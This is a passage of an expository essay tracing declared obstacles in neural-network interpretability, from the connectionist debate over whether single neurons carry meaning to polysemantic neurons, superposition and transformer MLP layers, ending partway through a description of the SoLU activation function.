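# Declared obstacles in neural network interpretability and what became of them

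## What the researchers are trying to do and what counts as an obstacle

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. It is needed because engineers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns, which is stored in millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the network's internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch a program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more loosely as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. An obstacle can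 therefore make the first aim impossible while only making the second harder to pursue.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that for decades conventional wisdom held that nobody could understand neural networks. Claims about what is impossible have affected this field. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published results on which functions particular network architectures could and could not represent, and Barez and colleagues count those results among the causes of a temporary decline in neural-network research. The results concerned what networks can compute, not whether people can understand them.

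A declared obstacle is a dated public statement that some property of neural networks blocks, or may block, a line of interpretability research. Researchers have made several since the 1980s. Several times, they have later announced that the obstacle was gone, was smaller than they had feared, or had never been quite what they thought. To judge either kind of statement, readers need to know what the parts of a network are.

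### A network with six neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes three numbers between −1 and 1 and has to output the absolute value of each. In between sit six neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, here ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons per input are enough, one for the positive side and one for the negative, and up to a harmless rescaling of the weights that is the solution training found. Given the inputs 0.5, 0 and −0.8, the network computes this:

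| Input | Positive-side neuron | Negative-side neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A neuron's activation is its value on a given input. The six neurons form a layer. Their activations, listed in order, form the layer's activation vector, (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8), which is a point in six-dimensional space.

A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The direction (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) picks out the first neuron. The direction (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) adds the first two, which gives the size of the first input regardless of its sign. No single neuron carries that quantity, but the first output computes exactly this sum. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Here, one neuron represents the feature "the first input is positive", while the direction (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) represents "the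 size of the first input". A circuit is a set of features or neurons, plus the weights between them, that together carry out a computation. This network has a circuit in which we can explain what every weight is for. Weights of 1 and −1 connect the first input to two neurons, and two weights of 1 connect those neurons to the first output.

Language models are bigger and have an extra component called the residual stream. Their architecture, the transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the residual stream is a running vector kept for each token. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out the now standard picture, in which each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back, so that x becomes x + layer(x). Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers take each token's vector separately and pass it through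 a wide layer of neurons much like the six above.

Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only where the architecture singles out individual coordinates, so the residual stream has no neurons. An MLP layer singles them out by applying its activation function to each coordinate separately, but nothing does this in the residual stream. One could multiply the stream's vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, which could change every coordinate without changing the model's behaviour. It is therefore close to meaningless to ask what coordinate 412 of the residual stream means, while the same question about neuron 412 in an MLP layer is reasonable, though it may not have a simple answer.

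"Feature" is the least settled term in this vocabulary. The glossary in Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*, defines it as any scalar function of the input, and calls a feature "meaningful" if it responds to something a person could articulate. Two years later, Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* found it unsatisfying to count any function, because a "car and cat detector" would then be as good a feature as a car detector. Bereska and Gavves exclude such mixtures by requiring that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, which is a cleaner definition but much harder to check. Elhage and colleagues used the word for whatever a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Since no definition is agreed on, any researcher who claims that a method finds a network's features has chosen one,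 knowingly or not.

### Why everything hangs on the unit

Olah compares interpreting a neural network to working out what a compiled program does without its source code. A programmer can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Likewise, we can interpret a weight only if we know what the input or neuron at each end represents, as we do for the −1 between the first input and the second neuron.

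If the network had fewer neurons, one of them might receive both the first and the third input with weight 1. An activation of 0.5 could then mean that the first input is 0.5 and the third is zero, or the reverse, or that they are 0.9 and −0.4. The weight from this neuron to the first output no longer has a single description, because sometimes it carries the size of the first input and sometimes it adds noise from the third. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing monosemantic. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly orthogonal directions.

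A layer has too many possible states for researchers to catalogue what it does in each one. If each neuron had only ten possible settings, six neurons would have a million combinations, and each further neuron would multiply that number by ten. If the layer can be broken into six parts that researchers can understand separately, they need a list of only six entries. This is why Olah wrote that the ability to decompose representations into such parts "seems essential for the success of mechanistic interpretability". On this view, the parts need not be neurons, although the work would be much easier if they were.

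Researchers don't yet know what the basic units of a neural network are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists this as a core problem of the field, because the obvious components (neurons, parameters, attention heads) often don't correspond to any functional role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that the units are products of two vectors, one for a role and one for whatever fills it, and warns that with the wrong basic units "our analyses will be doomed". Most declared obstacles amount to claims that someone has chosen the wrong unit.

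### How much a warning rules out

Some warnings concern only one method, such as the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a layer's activations. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains how a probe can mislead. An image network that detects dog heads will have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes one layer earlier. A probe can combine these and so appear to find a dog-head detector in that earlier layer, which may not have one. If the warning is right, researchers should distrust that inference from probes, but the warning doesn't apply to other methods.

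A broader claim is the conditional warning that the whole programme will fail unless somebody solves a certain problem. Olah's remark about decomposition is one example, and the 2023 essay's description of research directions "blocked by the need to resolve foundational issues like superposition" is another. Such warnings name the problem to be solved, and they tend to come from the people who run the programme and are about to work on that problem. They therefore also serve as research plans, and it would be odd to read them as pessimism.

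*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) holds that understanding is impossible in principle for some decisions of a superintelligent system, because no explanation of them can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. The paper's example is a network that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights gives an accurate but useless explanation, while naming only the top two gives a readable one that is wrong because the other 98 also counted. The general argument treats explanation as lossless compression, since a useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no scheme can shorten them all without loss. Some decisions will therefore have no exact explanation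 shorter than the model itself. Yampolskiy adds that even when an exact explanation exists, it may be beyond any human reader.

The counting is correct, but it is not enough to support the conclusion. It shows that some strings cannot be compressed, not that the decisions of trained networks are among them. Networks are trained on a world full of regularities, which is a reason to expect that their decisions can be compressed. For example, one line of algebra replaces the 36 weights between the layers of the absolute-value network. The argument also demands complete accuracy, a standard that explanations in other sciences do not meet. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such arguments, notes that this one depends on equating an explanation with a proof.

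*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the opposing view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems or, in a weaker form, most of it. This is also a conjecture. Neither side has shown whether real networks can be understood this way, so warnings that they may be impossible to understand in principle are hard to assess. Narrower warnings can be checked against what happened later.

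It is easy to confuse the strong and weak versions of a claim. Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that many papers sceptical of meaningful features were quite nuanced, but that the press had then embraced strong versions of their claims.

### What can become of an obstacle

An obstacle is solved when a method removes it. For the cramped network, the solution would be a procedure that uses the activations to identify which input activated the mixed neuron.

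An obstacle is bypassed when it still exists but no longer prevents researchers from understanding the model. An early example is transformers that have only attention layers. Their operations are linear enough that researchers can describe them entirely in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, without having to name the parts in between. A bypass can be temporary, though, and this one is not enough for most models, which also have MLP layers.

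An obstacle is reinterpreted when it turns out to be something else. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. These neurons turned out to respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, apparently as one way to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. They represented a concept nobody had thought of, so there was nothing to remove. Reinterpretation deserves some suspicion because it is the most convenient verdict for anyone who has failed to solve the problem. Obstacles that are still in the way are classed as standing.

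To decide between these verdicts, one has to ask whether the phenomenon was real, whether it blocked what people said it would block, and what removed it. Mixed neurons, for example, may be real without hindering someone who only wants an alarm that goes off when a model produces something dangerous. The last question is the easiest to get wrong, because a problem can also disappear when researchers switch to an easier goal. If a group sets out to write a network's pseudocode but settles for a good alarm, it has not solved the problem that blocked the pseudocode.

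### Why the researchers' word is not enough

The researchers who declare an obstacle are often the ones who later announce that it has been overcome, and they have had no agreed test for deciding whether it has. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field had no shared sense of how to evaluate its results. Even honest researchers can be misled, because networks contain so much correlated activity that a mistaken hypothesis will usually find some support, as the dog-head probe does. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports an explanation method that scored high even on random or corrupted features. Anyone who saw only its score on the real features would have thought it worked.

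A better test is to commit to a prediction and then interfere with the network. Olah and colleagues argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. If the explanation of the six-neuron network is right, switching off the last neuron, an operation known as ablation, should make the third output drop from 0.8 to 0 on the inputs in the table. The third output should stay correct whenever the third input is positive, and the other two outputs should not change.

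Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, hold up across runs and kinds of data, and predict failures that no one has seen yet. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified on chat-formatted text. It had looked like a finding about the model in general, but it failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

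Pessimistic statements need the same treatment. Olah and colleagues expected a mess when they began to trace the connections inside InceptionV1. Among other things, they found neurons that detect curves. The weights of these neurons were orderly enough that the researchers could set a replacement's weights by hand, and the replacement largely reproduced the original's behaviour.

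## 1986 to 2018: The claim that single neurons carry no meaning

The oldest declared obstacle to interpreting neural networks is the claim that it is pointless to read single neurons, the most obvious unit to read. The claim grew out of connectionism, a 1980s movement that modelled thinking with networks of simple neuron-like elements. Connectionists argued that a network need not reserve a neuron for each concept and often works better if it doesn't. Over the next three decades, other researchers extended this to the stronger view that a single neuron means nothing on its own. The original argument has held up well. Tests on image-recognition networks counted against the stronger view, although they left many questions open.

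### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare ways of coding items in neurons. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, used them again to distinguish the things people mean by "distributed". The example here has four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star) in four colours (red, green, blue, black), which makes sixteen items. For simplicity, every neuron is either on or off.

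| Code | Neurons needed | What a green square switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The "green square" neuron |
| Compositional | 8 | The "green" neuron and the "square" neuron |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as off, on, on, off |

The local code has a neuron for each item, so it is easy to read but needs many neurons. The compositional code has a neuron for each colour and each shape. The dense code gives each item one of the sixteen on/off patterns that four neurons can form. If the patterns are arbitrary, each neuron is on for eight items that have nothing in common.

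Researchers have called both the compositional code and the dense code distributed, because in both an item usually involves several neurons and each neuron helps to represent several items. People can interpret single neurons in the compositional code but not in the dense one, so a code can be called distributed whether or not its single neurons have a meaning. Olah calls the two strategies composition and superposition, and the dense code is an extreme case of superposition.

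The codes also differ in what later neurons can compute from them. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and red squares, but not for black squares or red circles. With the local code, it only needs positive weights from two neurons. With the compositional code, no neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold can do this. Call its weights from "black", "red", "circle" and "square" b, r, c and s. Both b + c and r + s must exceed the threshold, so b + r + c + s must be more than twice the threshold. But neither b + s nor r + c may exceed the threshold, so the same sum must be at most twice the threshold.

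*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a book chapter with the same title as Olah's note, had described this difficulty using the two coordinates of a dot. It treated the difficulty as part of the binding problem, which is that such a code doesn't record which features belong to the same object. For example, a red circle next to a black square activates the same four neurons as a red square next to a black circle.

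Composition and superposition both use up a group of neurons' possible states. A group of m on/off neurons has 2^m of these states. Representing n properties that can occur in any combination takes 2^n states, so m neurons can hold at most m such properties. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can hold 2^m items. Four neurons can thus store four properties that combine freely or sixteen mutually exclusive items. Olah argues that composition lets distributed representations generalise well, that superposition lets them store more features than there are neurons, and that a network gets more of one by giving up some of the other. This is his objection to writers who credit distributed representations with both advantages.

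A compromise is possible when properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Many combinations then never occur, so the network can use the spare states for something else. In another of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. The direction A + B therefore represents green, though no single neuron does.

Olah dismisses another sense of "distributed" as trivial. A network might have no more features than neurons, with the features' directions at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Single neurons would then look like mixtures of features, although one rotation of the whole space would make every feature readable. The difference matters to someone who reads neurons one at a time, and the later experiments on image networks depended on it.

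### What the connectionists said about single neurons

Hinton and colleagues were mainly arguing about efficiency. Suppose n neurons have to encode the position of a dot on a plane, and each neuron responds whenever the dot is inside its own circular zone of radius r. As the dot moves along a line, the set of active neurons changes each time the dot crosses a zone's boundary, so more crossings let the code distinguish more positions. The number of crossings is proportional to n × r, so bigger zones make the code more accurate. With k continuous parameters, the accuracy grows as n × r^(k−1). An edge in three-dimensional space has six such parameters, so doubling the radius makes the code 2^5 = 32 times as accurate.

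They called this coarse coding. It fails when many dots crowd together, because each zone then contains several of them and the pattern no longer shows which dots are present. Coarse coding therefore works only when the things it represents are sparse, which is also the condition for combining Olah's two strategies.

Their chapter applies the idea to meaning with a network that maps a word's spelling to a set of small semantic features. Each neuron in the middle layer responds to a set of words, such as all the four-letter words that start with a given letter, and supports every semantic feature of every word in its set. A semantic feature switches on only if all the active middle neurons support it, so the network finds the meaning of "cat" even though no neuron stands for "cat".

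This scheme fails when a wrong feature happens to get support from every active neuron. Let p be the share of words that have a given feature, w the number of words in each neuron's set, and u the number of middle neurons that a word activates. One neuron supports the wrong feature unless all the other w − 1 words in its set lack it, so the probability of a false feature is

f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

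Neurons can be vague as long as the features are rare. With p = 0.01, w = 20 and u = 10, each neuron has a 17% chance of supporting the wrong feature, but the chance that all ten do is about 2.5 in 100 million. If p is 0.1, the chance that all ten do rises to 23%.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small version with 20 words and 20 middle neurons, which got 99.9% of meanings right, and then removed single neurons. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word. Removing a neuron typically made several words slightly less reliable, whereas in a local code it would have destroyed one word. This early ablation experiment shows that a neuron can contribute a little to many things without storing any of them.

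None of this is a claim that single neurons are meaningless. Hinton and colleagues describe an active neuron as standing for a "microfeature" of an item, and say that it is "less specific in its meaning" than a neuron in a local code. They even recommend giving neurons sets of items whose membership implies something useful, which is close to recommending that neurons have a meaning. They warn interpreters that someone who builds a local network by hand, and so knows what each neuron stands for, may feel that they understand the network. This understanding can be illusory if the network's behavior depends on interactions among many neurons.

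Smolensky (1988) went further in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposing that the concepts people consciously use correspond to complex patterns over many neurons, that each neuron takes part in many such patterns, and that neurons are therefore "subconceptual". A subconceptual neuron can still be interpretable. In one of the paper's examples, a model that turns English verbs into their past tense has fine-grained features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Most English speakers have no such concept, but a phonetician can easily interpret the feature.

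Smolensky also thought that exact laws exist only at the level of neurons, and that descriptions in terms of concepts approximate them much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If that is right, a researcher can describe the neurons exactly but can't translate that description into ordinary concepts without losing something, which is the opposite of the problem people usually take from this literature. In an earlier chapter, *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models* (1986), Smolensky had treated neurons and patterns as two coordinate systems for the same space. Neither system is special in a purely linear network, but an activation function makes the neuron coordinates special, as it does in an MLP layer.

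In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) rejected both a code with one neuron per concept and a fully distributed code, and preferred a compact code closer to the first.

### How the claim hardened

Later accounts are often blunter than the originals. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, summarise Smolensky as saying that a microfeature is unintelligible by itself, because its interpretation depends on which others are present. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, attributes to Hinton and colleagues the view that the cooperation among neurons is "essentially irreducible", which is stronger than what their chapter says. Critics of connectionism turned the same reading into an objection. Goldsmith (1998) quotes the psychologist Christopher Green's complaint that a network's neurons and connections do not stand for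 anything, unlike the variables and rules of older models of the mind. Goldsmith replied that Green wanted individual elements of the model to match the phenomena it models, and that networks can be worth studying without such a match.

Robinson, a neurophysiologist who worked on eye movements, made the claim most bluntly. In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, Robinson (1992) argued that a network's hidden neurons, those between its input and its output, contain "bits and scraps of signals that yield only arcane hints" about what the network does. Robinson pointed out that neurophysiologists spend their careers examining such neurons, which engineers who use networks to control complicated systems don't bother to do. Simple models of the eye-movement system suggested that single neurons might become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex. Robinson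 concluded that explaining any real neural network cell by cell is futile, and that researchers might have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation.

This claim fully qualifies as a declared obstacle, and it includes a prediction about harder tasks. It is primarily about brains, but the argument uses artificial networks. The journal also published responses from other researchers.

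Tsuda (1992), in *Nonlinear dynamical systems theory and engineering neural network*, agreed that single-cell recordings would not be enough, but wanted researchers to look at timing before giving up on single cells. Some cells in the visual cortex change their preferred line orientation during a response, so signals that look mixed might separate over time. Tsuda conceded that one cell could carry only a few signals this way and that the complete code would still lie in the network. The suggestion does not help with an ordinary image-recognition network, where a neuron has a single value for each input and position and therefore no time course to inspect.

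Fetz's *Saving the baby*, in the same issue, gave an answer more useful for artificial networks, although it addressed different critics. Fetz was defending an article about neurons that control movement, which had itself been sceptical of simple interpretations. Fetz reported that as experimenters test more kinds of behaviour, fewer neurons correlate consistently with any one property of the movement. A neuron can therefore seem to mean one thing only because experimenters have tried too few situations. Fetz still wanted the recordings, because researchers could build them into simulated networks. There they could demonstrate a neuron's function by tracing its connections, whereas with an animal's neuron "one is only guessing".

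Fetz also disagreed with Robinson about "rogue cells", whose activity seems wrong for the task. Robinson thought that cells with appropriate activity outnumber them. Fetz suggested that the inappropriate parts of the rogue cells' signals might cancel, so that as a group they make an appropriate contribution. On that view, explaining an odd-looking neuron involves looking at its neighbours. Fetz's position seems stronger for artificial networks, where every weight is available, and researchers on circuits later traced the connections between neurons.

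Both camps were partly right about a network that Piercey and Dawson built. It had six hidden neurons, and they trained it to answer 312 questions, such as "Who is Victoria's father?", about six families with identical family trees. These neurons respond most strongly to one level of input and more weakly to anything above or below it. The researchers plotted each hidden neuron's activation for every question. The points fell into distinct bands, and the researchers checked what the questions in each band had in common.

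Two of the six neurons coded only which family the question was about. One of these had six bands, each containing all 52 questions about a single family. The other four neurons did not respond to the family and coarse-coded the person's place in the tree. Some of their bands had a simple description. For example, the largest band of one neuron contained exactly the questions that asked for a male relative. Other bands were awkward lists, such as certain people's daughters together with other people's sisters. No single band of these four neurons identified the answer, and the network identified the person by combining all four neurons.

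So a neuron can be readable without being sufficient, and one layer can contain different kinds of neurons. The network is weak evidence about networks in general because it is tiny and has an unusual activation function, but it refutes the claim that hidden neurons never have readable meanings.

### Random directions in image networks

Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues presented the modern version of the claim, along with an experiment, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They examined the usual way of interpreting a neuron in an image network, which is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. If φ(x) is a layer's activation vector for image x, the activation of neuron i is the dot product of φ(x) with a vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The researchers replaced this vector with a random one, which gives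 a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, and collected the images with the largest dot products.

In networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. Both sets seemed to share themes, such as similar strokes or similar objects. They concluded that there is no distinction between single neurons and random combinations of them, and that the space as a whole carries the meaning. If so, researchers who had catalogued neurons had been describing arbitrary directions.

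The procedure can't support that much. It uses a handful of images out of thousands, and a person decides whether they have something in common, with no score for how well the theme fits. It would also tend to give the same result whether or not neurons are special, because a trained network places similar images near each other, so the images furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. The top images also don't show how a neuron responds to the rest of its inputs, a limit the paper acknowledges. Fetz's experience with movement neurons points to the same risk.

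David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored neurons automatically instead of relying on a human judge. They assembled 63,305 images in which annotators had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of positions across all images where its activation was highest. The neuron's score for a concept was the overlap between the marked regions and the regions labelled with that concept, divided by the combined area of the two. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04.

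This allowed a direct test, in which the researchers applied a random rotation to the activation space of the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network. They used a version trained to recognise places. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce the same output. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did, whereas they should have matched about as many if meaning were spread evenly over all directions. Smaller rotations reduced the number of matches by less.

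For that layer and that measure, the result refutes the claim that neurons are no better than random directions. The strong claim was wrong, rather than an obstacle that a new method removed. The result also counts against Olah's trivial sense of "distributed" as the main explanation of what this network does, because if the features lay on randomly rotated axes, another random rotation would not have made them score worse. It also goes against Robinson's expectation about difficulty, since recognising places in photographs is far harder than the tasks in the eye-movement models.

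The count is weaker evidence of how pure the detectors were. At the threshold score of 0.04, up to 96% of the combined area could belong to the neuron's regions or the concept's regions but not to both. This threshold is fair for comparing neurons with rotated axes, because it applies to both, but it is low for claiming to know what a neuron does. The rotation test also compared neurons only with random directions. A carefully chosen direction might have matched a concept much better than any neuron, and the test would not have found it.

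### Does the network need its readable neurons?

A neuron might match a concept and still contribute nothing to the network's decisions. Ari Morcos, David Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class of image, such as one kind of animal, with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

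where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike and 1 for a neuron that responds to one class only. They then switched neurons off and recorded the loss in overall accuracy. Class selectivity turned out to be a poor predictor of the damage. Networks that had memorised random labels also depended more on single directions than networks that had learned something general. Morcos and colleagues suggested that researchers who concentrate on selective neurons may be looking in the wrong place.

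Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated this kind of experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and confirmed that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicts the loss in overall accuracy when it is removed. They then looked at each class separately and found that removing a single neuron hardly changed overall accuracy but could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. The neuron's selectivity predicted that loss well.

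The two findings are compatible because overall accuracy barely changes when a network loses a neuron that matters to only one class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a neuron that lowers accuracy on just one class by 30 percentage points lowers the average by 0.03 points. The disagreement was about what "important" should mean, and for someone who wants to know what a neuron does, damage by class is the better measure. It also distinguishes these image networks from the word network of 1986, in which losing a neuron typically did slight harm to several words.

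Neither experiment tested whether people can understand what a neuron represents, although readers on both sides could easily think they did. Ablation only shows what depends on a neuron. A neuron could be vital to one class for reasons nobody can explain. A neuron that detects fur, on the other hand, would have a clear meaning but low class selectivity, because it would respond to dozens of animals.

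By 2018, researchers had good evidence that some neurons in image networks match human concepts far better than random directions, and that particular classes depend on particular neurons. They had little evidence about how many neurons are like this. None of these tests covered language models, whose neurons became the subject of a new dispute in 2026. Looking back on this work in 2024, Bau wrote that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts while many others lack a clear one.

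The tests also could not distinguish composition from superposition. *Network Dissection* labelled each neuron with the concept that matched it best, so a neuron that responded to both dogs and something unrelated would have counted as a dog detector.

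## 2016 to 2023: Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Researchers had already found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied them with activation maximization, which starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. The resulting image should show what the neuron detects, but it was often a jumble of colours and object parts that did not belong together. The researchers suspected that it mixed several things the neuron responds to. For example, an output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of apples and to a shop front seen from the car park.

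So for each hidden neuron, they took the 1,000 images that activated it most, grouped them by how similar the network's activations were, and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group. Starting a visualization from each average gave a separate picture for each kind of image, which they called a facet. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but the facets differed more and more in higher layers.

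In the two hidden layers just before the output, some neurons seemed to be "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts". The picture for one of them looked part turtle and part scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so perhaps it had a single meaning, "something underwater". Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether their grouping had failed to separate the neuron's facets or the neuron really combined them because later neurons use it to recognise many classes. Two other visualisation methods did not settle the question.

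A neuron can have several facets without being polysemantic. InceptionV1, the image network that Olah and colleagues studied in *Zoom In*, detects dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right in two separate pathways that inhibit each other. A later neuron responds to either, so it has two facets but one meaning. A neuron is polysemantic only if its facets are unrelated, and whether they are depends on the level of description. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species, so any count of polysemantic neurons depends on the level used.

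### The cat neuron and the 25 connections

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that polysemantic neurons were widely known before they had a name, and were generally considered uninteresting. They became an obstacle when researchers wanted to read a network's weights.

*Zoom In* proposed to do that, based on three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called all three speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They offered only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim, such as curve detectors that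 turned up in four image networks.

The first claim is about directions, so it could hold even if many neurons had no single meaning. But Olah and colleagues mostly studied single neurons, and some of these responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that cats and cars might share some subtle property, because activation maximization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things. They called such neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda".

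They explained why with arithmetic. If neuron A has five meanings and connects to neuron B, which has another five, the single weight between them could be linking any of 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. One pair might be "cat faces are evidence for dogs" and another "car fronts are evidence for wheels". A researcher can't examine one pair separately from the other 24, because they all share the same weight.

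The problem grows with depth. If B connects to a neuron C in a third layer, and C also has five meanings, there are only two weights but 25 + 25 = 50 pairs of meanings. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 routes from a meaning of A through a meaning of B to a meaning of C. With m meanings per neuron, a chain of L neurons has m^L routes, compared with one if each neuron has a single meaning.

This is a worst case. Many of the 25 pairs may do nothing useful, and other neurons may cancel their effects. A car that activates A will also activate other neurons that a cat does not, so the whole layer can distinguish the two even though A cannot. The arithmetic shows how hard it can be to read weights one at a time, as Olah and colleagues proposed.

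### A car detector that spread into dog neurons

Olah and colleagues used a circuit from the later part of InceptionV1 to argue against the idea that polysemantic neurons were an accident, caused by the network having no way to detect cars without also detecting dogs. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of a patch and wheels at the bottom, and it seemed to respond only to cars. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car neuron's outgoing weights spread its signal over several neurons that mainly seemed to detect other things, particularly dogs.

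The network had therefore separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, a later layer can still determine which one a mixed neuron is responding to, and the network doesn't have to reserve a neuron for cars.

The circuit was good evidence that the network had at some point separated the two kinds of detection, but weaker evidence that it combined them to save neurons. Saving neurons would explain the pattern, but so might some unknown use for combining the two signals, and this was one circuit in one network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, argued that researchers had misread this canonical evidence.

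Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might either "unfold" a trained network into a larger one, in which several pure neurons replace each polysemantic neuron, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

Later work unfolded single neurons in image networks. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) traces which earlier neurons are responsible each time a neuron activates. In one case, a neuron responded to both mazes and hairy dogs through two different circuits, so the method replaced it with two "virtual" neurons. *DUNE* (2026) describes a version that divides a neuron's incoming weights among several subunits. Their activations add up exactly to the original neuron's, so the network's computation doesn't change. Both methods rely on each meaning coming from a different group of earlier neurons, so they should work less well where those neurons also respond to many unrelated things.

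### Language models: progress everywhere but the MLP layers

The successes of Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformers were in attention layers. These layers consist of units called heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers found induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". Induction heads rely on a head in an earlier layer that adds information to each token about the one before it, and the researchers could trace this interaction in the weights.

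They could do so because they studied models without MLP layers. Once the tokens a head attends to are fixed, the rest of its computation is matrix multiplication, so the researchers could multiply the matrices along each route through the model into a table that links input tokens to output tokens. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear activation function between its matrices, so they can't be multiplied together in this way.

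The researchers reported "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far" and called this a major weakness. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the residual stream has d dimensions, an attention layer has four matrices with d² weights each. An MLP layer typically has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights, which makes 8d² out of a total of 12d². Researchers could understand less than the remaining third without understanding the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with those layers. They wrote that the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons, and that they had found few.

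Six months later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the failure to understand MLP layers appeared to be "a major blocker to further progress." They attributed this failure to polysemantic neurons, which seemed especially common in language models, and tried the second of the 2020 remedies.

### Changing the activation function

Elhage and colleagues trained language models with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU. A standard activation function treats each neuron separately. SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete. It multiplies the value x_i of each neuron by that neuron's share of the layer's total, after exponentiating every value:

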